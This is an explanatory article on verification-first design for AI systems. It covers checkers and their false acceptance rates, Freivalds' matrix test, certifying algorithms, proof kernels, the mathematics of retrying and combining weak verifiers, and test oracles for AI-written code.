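# Verification-First Design and Test Harnesses for Reliable AI Systems

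## What it means to build an AI system around checks

Verification-first design is a way of building software around an AI model that can't be relied on to be right. Engineers first decide how to check the model's outputs, then build the rest of the system so that only outputs that pass the check go further. The approach suits language models, which produce code, proofs and plans quickly but make mistakes that often look much like right answers. It draws on about fifty years of computer science on getting trustworthy results from untrusted programs.

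Suppose a developer at an online shop wants a function that sorts a day's orders by time. The developer first writes a specification, which states what counts as a correct result. Here, the function must return exactly the orders it was given, earliest first. An AI model, the generator, then writes the function. A checker, in this case a short program, runs the function on some lists of orders and compares each result with the specification. If every result passes, the system accepts the function. If one fails, the system sends the failing case back to the model for another try. After, say, five failed tries, the system abstains, which means it delivers nothing and leaves the job to a person. Without the option to abstain, it would deliver the model's last attempt whether or not it was correct.

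The checker can also be wrong. If it checks only that the times ascend, it will pass a function that returns an empty list or drops every second order. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) warn in *Certifying Algorithms* that a checker for sorting must also confirm that the output holds the same elements as the input. Passing a wrong output is a false acceptance, which lets an error leave the system. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker passes. A checker can also reject a correct output. If two orders have the same time, a correct function may list them in either sequence, but a test that stores only one expected list will reject one of them. This is a false rejection, which leads to retries and abstentions, and its rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects.

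The trusted base is everything that must be correct before an acceptance can be trusted. In the shop, it includes the specification, the checker, the interpreter that runs the code and the machine underneath. The design is meant to keep the generator outside this base, because nobody can read a large neural network the way a person can read a page of checking code.

### Why checking can cost less than finding

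If checking an answer always took as much work as producing it, the loop would gain little. For many problems it takes far less, and matrix multiplication is a case where the two costs can be compared closely. A matrix is a table of numbers. To get the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the product $AB$, one multiplies row $i$ of $A$ by column $j$ of $B$, term by term, and adds up. Suppose a generator receives $A$ and $B$ below and returns $C$:

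$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&9\\7&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The true product has a 7 in the bottom right corner, so $C$ is wrong. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to detect such errors without computing $AB$. The checker picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones, multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For 2-by-2 matrices there are four possible choices of $r$:

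| $r$ | $Br$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (4, 7) | (4, 7) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (4, 1) | (9, 7) | (9, 8) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (13, 14) | (13, 15) | reject |

Half the choices of $r$ expose the error, and at least half do for any wrong product, whatever the size of the matrices. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some nonzero entry $d$ in some column $j$. If every entry of $r$ except the $j$-th is fixed, switching the $j$-th from 0 to 1 changes the entry of $Dr$ in the same row as $d$ by $d$, so at most one of the two settings can make that entry zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most $1/2^{20}$, less than one in a million. The test never rejects a correct product.

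The bound holds whatever produced $C$, whether a careless program, a language model or an adversary, provided that $r$ is random and the generator has no access to it beforehand. A generator with advance access to $r = (1, 0)$ could put anything in the second column without affecting the check. The design of the check also matters. If a 1,000-by-1,000 product has a single wrong entry, comparing 20 randomly chosen entries finds it about once in 50,000 attempts. Freivalds' test does better because every entry of $C$ has a chance to affect the comparison.

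A round consists of three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about $3n^2$ elementary multiplications for $n$-by-$n$ matrices. Until November 2026, nobody could rule out that computing the product also takes only about $n^2$ operations, and many researchers expected that it does. OpenAI then published a proof that the true exponent is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) states that, for every $n$, an arithmetic circuit needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs explicit methods that come arbitrarily close to $n^{9/4}$. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that a rebuild of the proof's formal version passed two separate proof-checking programs.

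So checking now has a proven advantage for matrix products, though a modest one. The ratio between $n^{2.25}$ and $n^2$ is the fourth root of $n$, which is only 10 at $n = 10{,}000$, and 20 rounds of checking would more than cancel it. The gap is much wider in practice because, as Maier notes, the new result does not change practical computing. The ordinary method takes $n^3$ multiplications, or a trillion at this size, compared with about 6 billion for 20 rounds of checking. Other tasks may have a larger gap or none at all. Judging an essay, for example, can take as much skill as writing one.

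### Trusting the checker in place of the program

Engineers wanted this kind of protection from ordinary software bugs long before language models. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan began a theory of program checking. Kompella and Adleman (1991) give Blum's definition in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*. A checker receives a program $P$, an input $I$ and a confidence level $k$, and it may run $P$ on other inputs. If $P$ is right on every input, the checker must answer "correct" with probability at least $1 - 1/2^k$. If $P$ is wrong on $I$, it must answer "buggy" with at least that probability. If $P$ is right on $I$ but wrong elsewhere, either answer is allowed. Every computable problem has a trivial checker, which runs a program already known to be correct and compares results. Kompella and Adleman therefore ask for checkers that run much faster than any program for the problem,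 not counting the time $P$ spends on the checker's queries.

Their example is the operation behind RSA encryption, finding the remainder when $a^b$ is divided by $m$. Since $a^b \cdot a^f = a^{b+f}$, the checker can pick a random $f$, run $P$ for all three powers, and test whether the product of the first two answers leaves the same remainder as the third. Suppose $P$ gives 4 instead of 5 as the remainder of $3^5$ divided by 7. With $f = 2$, and $P$ right on the other two powers, the left side is $4 \cdot 2 = 8$, which leaves 1, while $3^7$ leaves 3, so the checker detects the bug. This test is not enough, because a program that always answers 1 passes it for every $f$. The checker therefore tests the smallest exponents directly and works upwards, using exponents it has already tested to test larger ones. The number of multiplications it needs grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of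 $b$ and of $m$, while the number needed by the fastest known way to compute the power grows with the logarithm of $b$. For numbers 2,048 binary digits long, the double logarithm is 11 and the single logarithm is 2,048, before constant factors.

Users must trust the checker, its random numbers and the machine that runs it. They don't need to trust $P$, or the hardware and operating system it runs on, because a fault in any of them shows up in the answers. But the definition treats $P$ as a fixed function, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. The scheme therefore doesn't suit AI generators well, at least where the checker depends on repeated queries.

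McConnell and colleagues describe certifying algorithms, which avoid the repeated queries by returning a witness with each answer. A witness is evidence that lets a simple checker confirm that this particular answer is right. Suppose a program must decide whether wedding guests can sit at two tables so that no two who have quarrelled share one. If the answer is yes, the witness is a seating plan. If the answer is no, the witness is a ring of an odd number of guests, in which each has quarrelled with the next and the last has quarrelled with the first. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between tables, but because their number is odd, the first and last would end up at the same one. The checker only has to confirm that the ring has an odd number of guests and that its quarrels are on the list of known quarrels. Users don't need to know the theorem that such a ring exists whenever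 no seating plan does.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this design after finding a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. LEDA 2.0 had a test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines, and it wrongly rejected some networks that can. The error was in the implementation of an algorithm well known to be correct. The later module, which draws such networks or proves that it is impossible, has 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. For another LEDA problem, finding the largest set of non-overlapping pairs in a network, the program has 280 lines and the checker 26. Producing a witness initially made the drawing test slower. The first certifying version took time proportional to the square of the network's size, while the old test took time proportional to the size itself, and Mehlhorn and Näher needed some time to close that gap. Writing checkers also forced them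 to state exactly what each program was meant to do, which exposed assumptions missing from their specifications, such as that a network has no isolated points.

The user of a certifying algorithm has to trust only the checker, a few basic data structures, the short argument that a valid witness proves the answer, and a copy of the input that the program cannot alter. The program can be buggy, malicious, or tampered with, but any answer that passes the check is still correct. The design allows for some false rejections, because the checker will sometimes refuse a correct answer that comes with a bad witness.

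The same division of labour works for mathematical proof. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, traces one line of theorem-proving programs to LCF, a proof checker that Robin Milner developed at Stanford in 1972. Its Edinburgh successor let users write their own proof-search procedures in a programming language called ML. In ML every value has a type, such as number or text, and Milner's group added a type for theorems. Only a small set of functions, one for each basic rule of logic, can create a value of that type. Paulson (2012), in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)*, quotes the system's 1979 preface: however complex the users' procedures, "only inferences can compute such values". A faulty search procedure can therefore fail or run forever, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

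The functions that apply the rules form the kernel. Users have to trust the kernel, the logic it implements and the ML system that protects the theorem type, but they don't have to trust the code that searches for proofs, which can stay outside the kernel. The University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* says this design greatly reduces the possibility of unsound results. Lean, the proof assistant that now checks much AI-written mathematics, also has a small kernel.

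In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), George Necula and Peter Lee used proofs to decide whether a computer should run code from an untrusted source. They worked with the core of an operating system, also called a kernel (unrelated to LCF's kernel), where a bad program can damage everything else on the machine. The system publishes a safety policy. For a packet filter, a small program that selects network traffic, the policy might allow access only to the packet and the filter's own scratch memory. Whoever supplies the filter attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the receiving system checks the proof. Necula and Lee stress that this check needs neither cryptography nor any outside authority.

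Checking the safety proof for one of Necula and Lee's packet filters took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once, and the filter then ran with no run-time overhead (Necula and Lee, 1996). Producing a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds when the programmer did not have to step in, according to Lee (1996), which is well over a thousand times as long as checking it. Users have to trust the safety policy, the proof checker and the checker's description of what each machine instruction does, but they don't have to trust the supplier, the supplier's tools or the program that found the proof. The proof guarantees only that the code follows the policy, so a filter that safely selects the wrong packets still passes.

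### One output, every input, and how often

People call all these systems "verified", but the word covers claims that need quite different evidence. Freivalds' test and the witness checkers support a claim about one output, such as that this product or this seating answer is right. McConnell and colleagues call this instance correctness and emphasise that it leaves open whether the program will be right on the next input. Instance correctness is often enough when a checker examines every output before anyone uses it.

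A claim about every input is much stronger. Running a program on a thousand inputs does not establish it, because the program may fail on the next one. Establishing it requires a proof about the program and, strictly speaking, about the compiler, operating system and processor it depends on. McConnell and colleagues think such proofs are often more realistic for a short checker than for the program it checks.

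The two claims are easy to confuse with AI-written code, because the model's output is itself a program. A proof that the shop's sorting function handles every possible list covers all inputs to that function, but it shows only that one of the model's outputs was correct. The next function the model writes will need its own proof.

To estimate how often a system fails, testers run it on a random sample of tasks and count the failures. The result is an average for tasks of that kind and doesn't guarantee success on any particular one. Even a sample with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that fails on 1 percent of tasks still has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 random ones without a failure.

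The one-in-a-million figure for Freivalds' test bounds the chance that the test accepts a product, given that the product is wrong. It is not the share of accepted products that are wrong, which also depends on the generator. If a generator never produced a correct product, the checker would accept almost nothing from it, and everything it did accept would be wrong.

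## How much reliability a checker adds

How often an accepted output is correct depends on the generator as well as the checker. Let $p$ be the generator's success rate, meaning the share of its outputs that are correct. Let $t$ be the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, and $f$ its false acceptance rate. Suppose $p = 0.2$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are correct and 800 are wrong. The checker accepts 180 of the correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones, so 180 of the 220 accepted outputs, or 82%, are correct. In general:

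$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

A weaker generator or a harder task lowers this figure sharply. With $p = 0.02$, the same checker accepts 18 correct outputs and 49 wrong ones, so only 27% of the outputs it accepts are correct.

In terms of odds, the number of correct outputs for each wrong one, the formula is simpler because the check just multiplies the odds by $t/f$, which is 18 here. Reducing false acceptances therefore helps far more than reducing false rejections. At $p = 0.02$, cutting $f$ to 0.01 raises the share of correct outputs from 27% to 65%, while raising $t$ to 1 raises it only to 29%. A checker with $t = f$ accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, so it adds no reliability.

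### Retrying until something passes

Retrying after a rejection makes it likelier that something passes. But on a given task, an accepted output has the same chance of being correct whether it came on the first attempt or the fiftieth. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact result for up to $N$ independent attempts. Let $s = pt + (1-p)f$ be the chance that one attempt passes. The system then delivers a correct output with probability

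$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets approaches 1 as $N$ grows, so the result converges to the value given by the acceptance formula, not to 100%. The table shows the results for the two generators above.

| Attempts allowed | $p = 0.2$: correct / wrong / nothing delivered | $p = 0.02$: correct / wrong / nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% / 4% / 78% | 2% / 5% / 93% |
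| 5 | 58% / 13% / 29% | 8% / 21% / 71% |
| 20 | 81% / 18% / 1% | 20% / 55% / 25% |
| No limit | 82% / 18% / 0% | 27% / 73% / 0% |

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with no limit on attempts, the average number is $1/s$. That is about 4.5 for the stronger generator and 15 for the weaker one. Extra attempts with the weaker generator deliver 2.7 wrong outputs for every correct one, so a system that abstains early does less damage.

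### Errors over a long task

AI agents often work through long chains of steps in which one mistake can ruin the result. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Now suppose a checker examines every step, never rejects a correct one, catches 95% of errors and sends each caught error back until something passes. The acceptance formula applies to each step, with $p = 0.99$, $t = 1$ and $f = 0.05$:

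$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.05} \approx 0.9995, \qquad 0.9995^{100} \approx 0.95$$

The checks raise the success rate from 37% to about 95%. The gain is this large because the generator is good at each step, so a retry nearly always works.

A checker that disturbs correct steps can undo the gain. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, models a checker whose rejections trigger a repair. Let $r$ be the chance that a repair fixes a real error, and $b$ the chance that a needless repair breaks a correct step. In the notation used here, the check helps only if

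$$(1-p)(1-f)\,r > p\,(1-t)\,b$$

The left side is the chance that the check fixes a wrong step, and the right side is the chance that it breaks a correct one. Dastidar measured these rates for a spreadsheet checker in a product that Dastidar's company sells. The checker caught about 20% of failures, repairs fixed about 75% of those, and no false alarm damaged a correct result. A check with the same rates at each of the 100 steps would raise overall success only from 37% to 43%. If it also broke more than about one correct step in 660, it would do more harm than good.

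The 95% figure also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier tries. Suppose instead that the model makes no random errors but fails on 1% of steps however many times it tries. Retrying then adds nothing, and the task still succeeds 37% of the time. The checks do turn many wrong results into abstentions. With a limit of five tries per step and an independent 5% chance of false acceptance on each try, about 54% of runs end in an abstention and 9% in a wrong result. If half the errors persist across retries and half are random, the checks raise success to about 59%.

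Errors that recur when an agent tries again seem to be common. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 runs, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to recover. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, so a better check was often possible. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs.

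Errors also lead to further errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human annotators marking the first mistake. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs with a mistake. This clustering hardly changes the success rate without a checker. If the average error rate is 1% per step and an error makes the next step 12 times more likely to be wrong, a 100-step task succeeds about 40% of the time, compared with 37% if errors are independent. But clustering makes checking harder, because a step that follows sensibly from an earlier mistake can look right.

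Rahman and colleagues also asked six leading models to find the first mistake in each run. The best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Searching a whole run differs from judging one step, but the result gives little reason to expect a 95% catch rate from a general-purpose model. A small model trained on the annotations did better than all six. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes runs that tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

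Engineers can sometimes bring errors close to independence. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call handled each move, with only the solution strategy and the current position in its prompt. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$ and has one rival, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right answer with probability

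$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000, an unchecked run would almost certainly fail, while requiring a three-vote lead gives about a 99.9% chance of completing every move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Errors were less independent than the formula assumes. If they were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer made these double errors less common, and the full run finished without an error, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. Most real tasks don't divide so neatly into small steps with a known strategy and one right answer.

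### What repeated sampling achieved

Interest in large-scale retrying owes much to *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o, at less than a third of the cost.

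These models are long out of date, but the same experiments exposed a limit that remains. A system can generate a correct answer and still be unable to pick it out. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Without a test suite, the system had to pick an answer by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, these methods improved accuracy at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

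Test suites make selection easier, but they also accept some incorrect programs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that these false acceptances limit the gains from retrying. The study used the tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as the checker, and the much larger test set of HumanEval+ to determine whether each accepted program was correct. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so those models could not match GPT-4o however often they retried.

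Stroebl and colleagues then gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and gave 0 for delivering nothing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though making more attempts did not itself lower the score. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

The acceptance formula helps to explain such low limits. With a penalty of 4, an output is worth delivering only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. For the checker with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, this means $p$ must be above about 18%. A task that has already failed several attempts is probably hard, so its $p$ is probably lower. Suppose half the tasks have $p = 0.2$ and half have $p = 0.02$. With one attempt each, 69% of accepted outputs are correct. With up to 20 attempts each, only 58%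 are, because the easy tasks pass early and the later acceptances come mostly from the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and they found no clear reason for the difference.

The share of wrong programs that pass, $f$, can rise as the generator gets stronger. On the same HumanEval tests, Iyengar found that $f$ rises from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two papers define "false positive rate" differently. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program.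 The formula then gives 88% correct among the weak model's accepted programs and 97% among the strong model's. The strong model does better because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass. Developers therefore need to measure $f$ again whenever they change the generator.

### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

A developer can spend a fixed budget on more attempts, a stronger model or more checks per attempt. Iyengar's SPLIT method for choosing among these extends the formula to errors that are not independent, for example by accounting for differences in problem difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

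Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits how much switching to a second model helps. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B across MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. SPLIT represents this with a Gaussian copula, which links the two models' success rates through a pair of correlated normal variables without changing the distribution of either model's rates. Mixing these two models would add 5 percentage points if their failures were independent. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

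Repeated checks of one output also tend to agree, even when they are wrong. SPLIT gives each output a propensity $q$, the chance that any single check accepts it. Checks are independent once $q$ is fixed, but a persuasive wrong answer has a high $q$, so it keeps passing. On MATH-500, another set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight model judges.

To estimate all this, a developer runs a pilot on a set of tasks, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task, and records which samples are correct and which the checker accepts. Because so few samples give only a rough success rate for each task, SPLIT estimates how the rates vary across the pilot tasks and pulls each rough figure towards that pattern, a technique called empirical Bayes. It then predicts the success rate of every option that fits the budget and picks the one with the highest predicted rate.

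Iyengar fitted SPLIT on half the tasks of each dataset and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell below the best choice in hindsight when the budget had to cover both answers and model judges. A judge call used as much of the budget as generating an answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
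| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| SPLIT, assuming that judge calls are independent | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |

In every setting, at least one version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points below it in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because small budgets did not cover even one of its samples. Three samples from a small model did much better there. On real software issues, a version of SPLIT that used the same checker error rates for every task lost 2.36 points, one that let them vary by task lost 0.33, and an automatic choice between the two lost 0.56.

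SPLIT ranks options better than it forecasts success rates. In one programming test, its largest forecast errors averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but its choices lost only 0.2 to 1.2 points because most of the error affected all options alike. The formal guarantee allows a loss of 60 points or more at these sample sizes, which is too loose to be useful, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. SPLIT also needs a pilot that resembles later use. When Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest coding agents to predict the results of newer ones, every forecasting method's predictions were far too low.

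In Iyengar's results on software issues, using no checker worked best with one attempt, a lenient checker with two, and a stricter one with four or more. With a single attempt, a model judge cut the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. But this scoring treats an abstention as no better than a wrong answer. Checking a single attempt can still be worthwhile where a wrong answer is worse than abstaining, as in the experiments of Stroebl and colleagues.

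When many tasks share one budget, the order of attempts also matters. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compare finishing each task before starting the next with giving every unsolved task one attempt in turn. They prove that, when task difficulty is unknown beforehand, taking turns solves more tasks on average for the same number of attempts. Each failure suggests that a task is hard, so an untried task is more likely to be solved on the next attempt. The result holds for imperfect checkers as long as $t$ is greater than $f$. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that correct answers were shorter than wrong ones in every workload it covers, so avoiding hopeless tasks also reduces the amount of text generated.

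Iyengar tested a related policy that stops work on a programming problem at the first accepted output and shifts the remaining effort to unsolved problems. In simulations based on measured success rates, this policy raised success by about half a point over a fixed plan.

### Combining weak checkers

Two independent checkers can be much better than one. If both have $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$ and both accept an output, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of $18 \times 18 = 324$. At $p = 0.02$, the chance that it is correct rises from 2% to 87%, compared with 27% after one check. If the second checker always agrees with the first, the chance stays at 27%. Requiring two independent checkers to accept also rejects more correct outputs, since only 81% pass both, compared with 90% for one.

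In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to 33 reward models and model judges. Their system, Weaver, turns each checker's score into a vote for or against an answer and drops the weakest checkers. To weight the remaining votes, it estimates how accurate each checker is, using correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. It also uses how often each pair of checkers agrees, which reveals their accuracies if they err independently. Weaver then combines the votes with Bayes' rule, as in the example above.

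Given 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver chose a correct one 87.7% of the time, averaged over four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. Majority voting reached 72.2%, averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models reached 69.1%, and taking the first answer reached 68.4%. A perfect checker would have reached 91.9%. Running so many checkers takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained one small model to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the compute used for checking by up to 99.97%.

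The assumption of independence is only roughly true. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added checker helped less, because checkers shared biases on the hard questions. When Iyengar used Weaver's scores to pick answers, he got 86% to 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on 646 GPQA questions. A single judge call did better on those GPQA questions, at 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on a different selection of GPQA questions.

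Repeating a check is the extreme case of adding a similar checker. If every repeat gives the same verdict, as when a program reruns a fixed test on the same deterministic code, the repeats add nothing. If the verdicts vary, a majority vote reinforces the more common one, whether it is right or wrong. According to Iyengar, with a large number of attempts, voting lowers the share of accepted outputs that are correct exactly when it raises $f$ by a larger factor than $t$.

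In one of Iyengar's examples, a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers with a probability of 75% each, and the rest with a probability of 5% each. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, voting leaves $t$ at 0.9. With $p = 0.4$, voting therefore lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct from 56% to 50%.

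Real judges on MATH-500 came close to this. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote over nine, each to a judge picked at random from eight, raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The final success rate barely changed. On GPQA, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct ones by 7%. Success there rose by 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

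## Tests and other checks that run the output

A checker's false acceptance rate depends on what it examines, because it can't catch errors that don't show up there. Most checkers for AI-written code run the code and examine its behavior. The online shop's function must return exactly the orders it was given, earliest first. It is simple enough to show what each kind of check needs and which bugs it misses.

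### Six checks on one sorting function

A format or type check confirms that the output has the right form, here that the function takes a list of orders and returns a list of orders. A function that returns the list unsorted would still pass. In *No Room for Bugs*, Hellerstein (2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, such as memory safety, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Programming languages can enforce many universal properties by refusing to compile code that might violate them. Sorting by time is specific to this function, so the developer needs another check for it.

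An example test runs a function on a stored input and compares the result with a stored answer. Suppose a test for a function that sorts orders by time supplies orders from 9:30, 9:10 and 9:50 and expects 9:10, 9:30, 9:50. A function that goes through the list only once, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, passes this test but returns 9:30, 9:10, 9:50 when given 9:50, 9:30, 9:10. More examples would expose the bug, but the developer has to think of the cases that matter and work out each answer.

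In property-based testing, the developer states rules that every result must obey, and a tool generates the inputs. The rules here are that times never descend and that the output contains the same orders as the input. If the function stores each order in a table under its time, an order overwrites any earlier one with the same time. The rules would catch the lost order, but the tool rarely generates two orders with the same time. If it generates 100 lists of ten random times, precise to the second, the chance that any list contains a repeated time is only about 5%. Yet a shop with 500 orders spread evenly over the day would lose at least one on about three days in four.

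Fuzzing tries far more inputs, often by altering earlier ones that reached new parts of the program. It usually looks only for crashes, freezes and memory errors, so it needs no stored answers or rules. A fuzzer would soon produce a repeated time, but it would report nothing because losing an order doesn't crash the program. Even millions of inputs are only a sample, whereas a machine-checked proof can cover every input.

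If the shop has an older sorting program that it trusts, a checker can run both programs on generated inputs and compare the results. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes this method for compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. The tester generates a random program and checks that it does the same thing after compilation as before. Such searches can get stuck finding new ways to trigger a bug they have already found. Comparison also misses errors that both programs share. If both compare times as text, both put 10:15 before 9:30, and the results agree. Like a single stored answer, the old program's output can also make the checker reject correct results when orders have the same time.

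AI agents often change something instead of returning a value. If an agent has to save the sorted orders in a shop's database, the checker can inspect the database afterwards. The test harness has to start with the database in a known state, and the developer has to specify which changes are allowed. A check that covers only the saved orders will pass an agent that saved them correctly but also deleted the customers' addresses.

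### The oracle problem

Every test needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, called a test oracle. The difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. Sorting is an easy case because the output only has to be in order and contain the same items as the input. Most programs have no such short definition of a correct result and no trusted older version to compare against.

Crashes provide an oracle that works for almost any program. Anthropic restricted one of its searches for security flaws to memory corruption because crashes and memory-checking tools make such flaws easy to confirm. But a program with a logic error keeps running. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) describes a macOS bug that let any local user change who owned system files and gain full control of the computer. The bug caused no crash, and hardware protections for memory did not stop it.

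A language model can supply some of the missing rules by working out what code is meant to do. In one project, an Anthropic agent inferred properties of popular Python libraries, wrote property-based tests for them and found hundreds of potential bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a model to find violations of a program's implicit rules:

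- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and tests its guesses.
- In informal correctness proofs, it argues in ordinary language that the code obeys a rule, and a gap in the argument points to a possible bug.
- In symbolic execution, an engine traces the code with symbols in place of input values and solves for inputs that would reach a chosen point.
- In the fuzzing method, the model assists a fuzzer, for example by writing checks for it.

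The comparison used 21 known logic bugs, mostly from the database program SQLite and the image library image-png. According to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), the researchers solved their own oracle problem by comparing the code from before and after each fix. They gave the model the unfixed version and counted a bug as found if one of the model's inputs produced different results in the two versions. They ran each method three times per bug. In half of the trials, they also told the model which rule the code broke. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos 5.

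| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods did best, probably because they make the most direct use of the model's ability to infer what code is for. Fuzzing requires someone to turn the rule into a check that a program can run, and then an input that happens to break the rule. Pogorelec notes that even the 13 bugs listed under symbolic execution came from the model reading the source code. The engine confirmed only two of them. Knowing the rule nearly doubled the score for code review, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what the program was supposed to do.

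The set of bugs is small, and Antipov notes that newer models remember some of them from training. This makes it hard to interpret the improvement across models in code review without the rule, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But the models also found 316 bugs outside the set, 127 of which were neither known nor already fixed.

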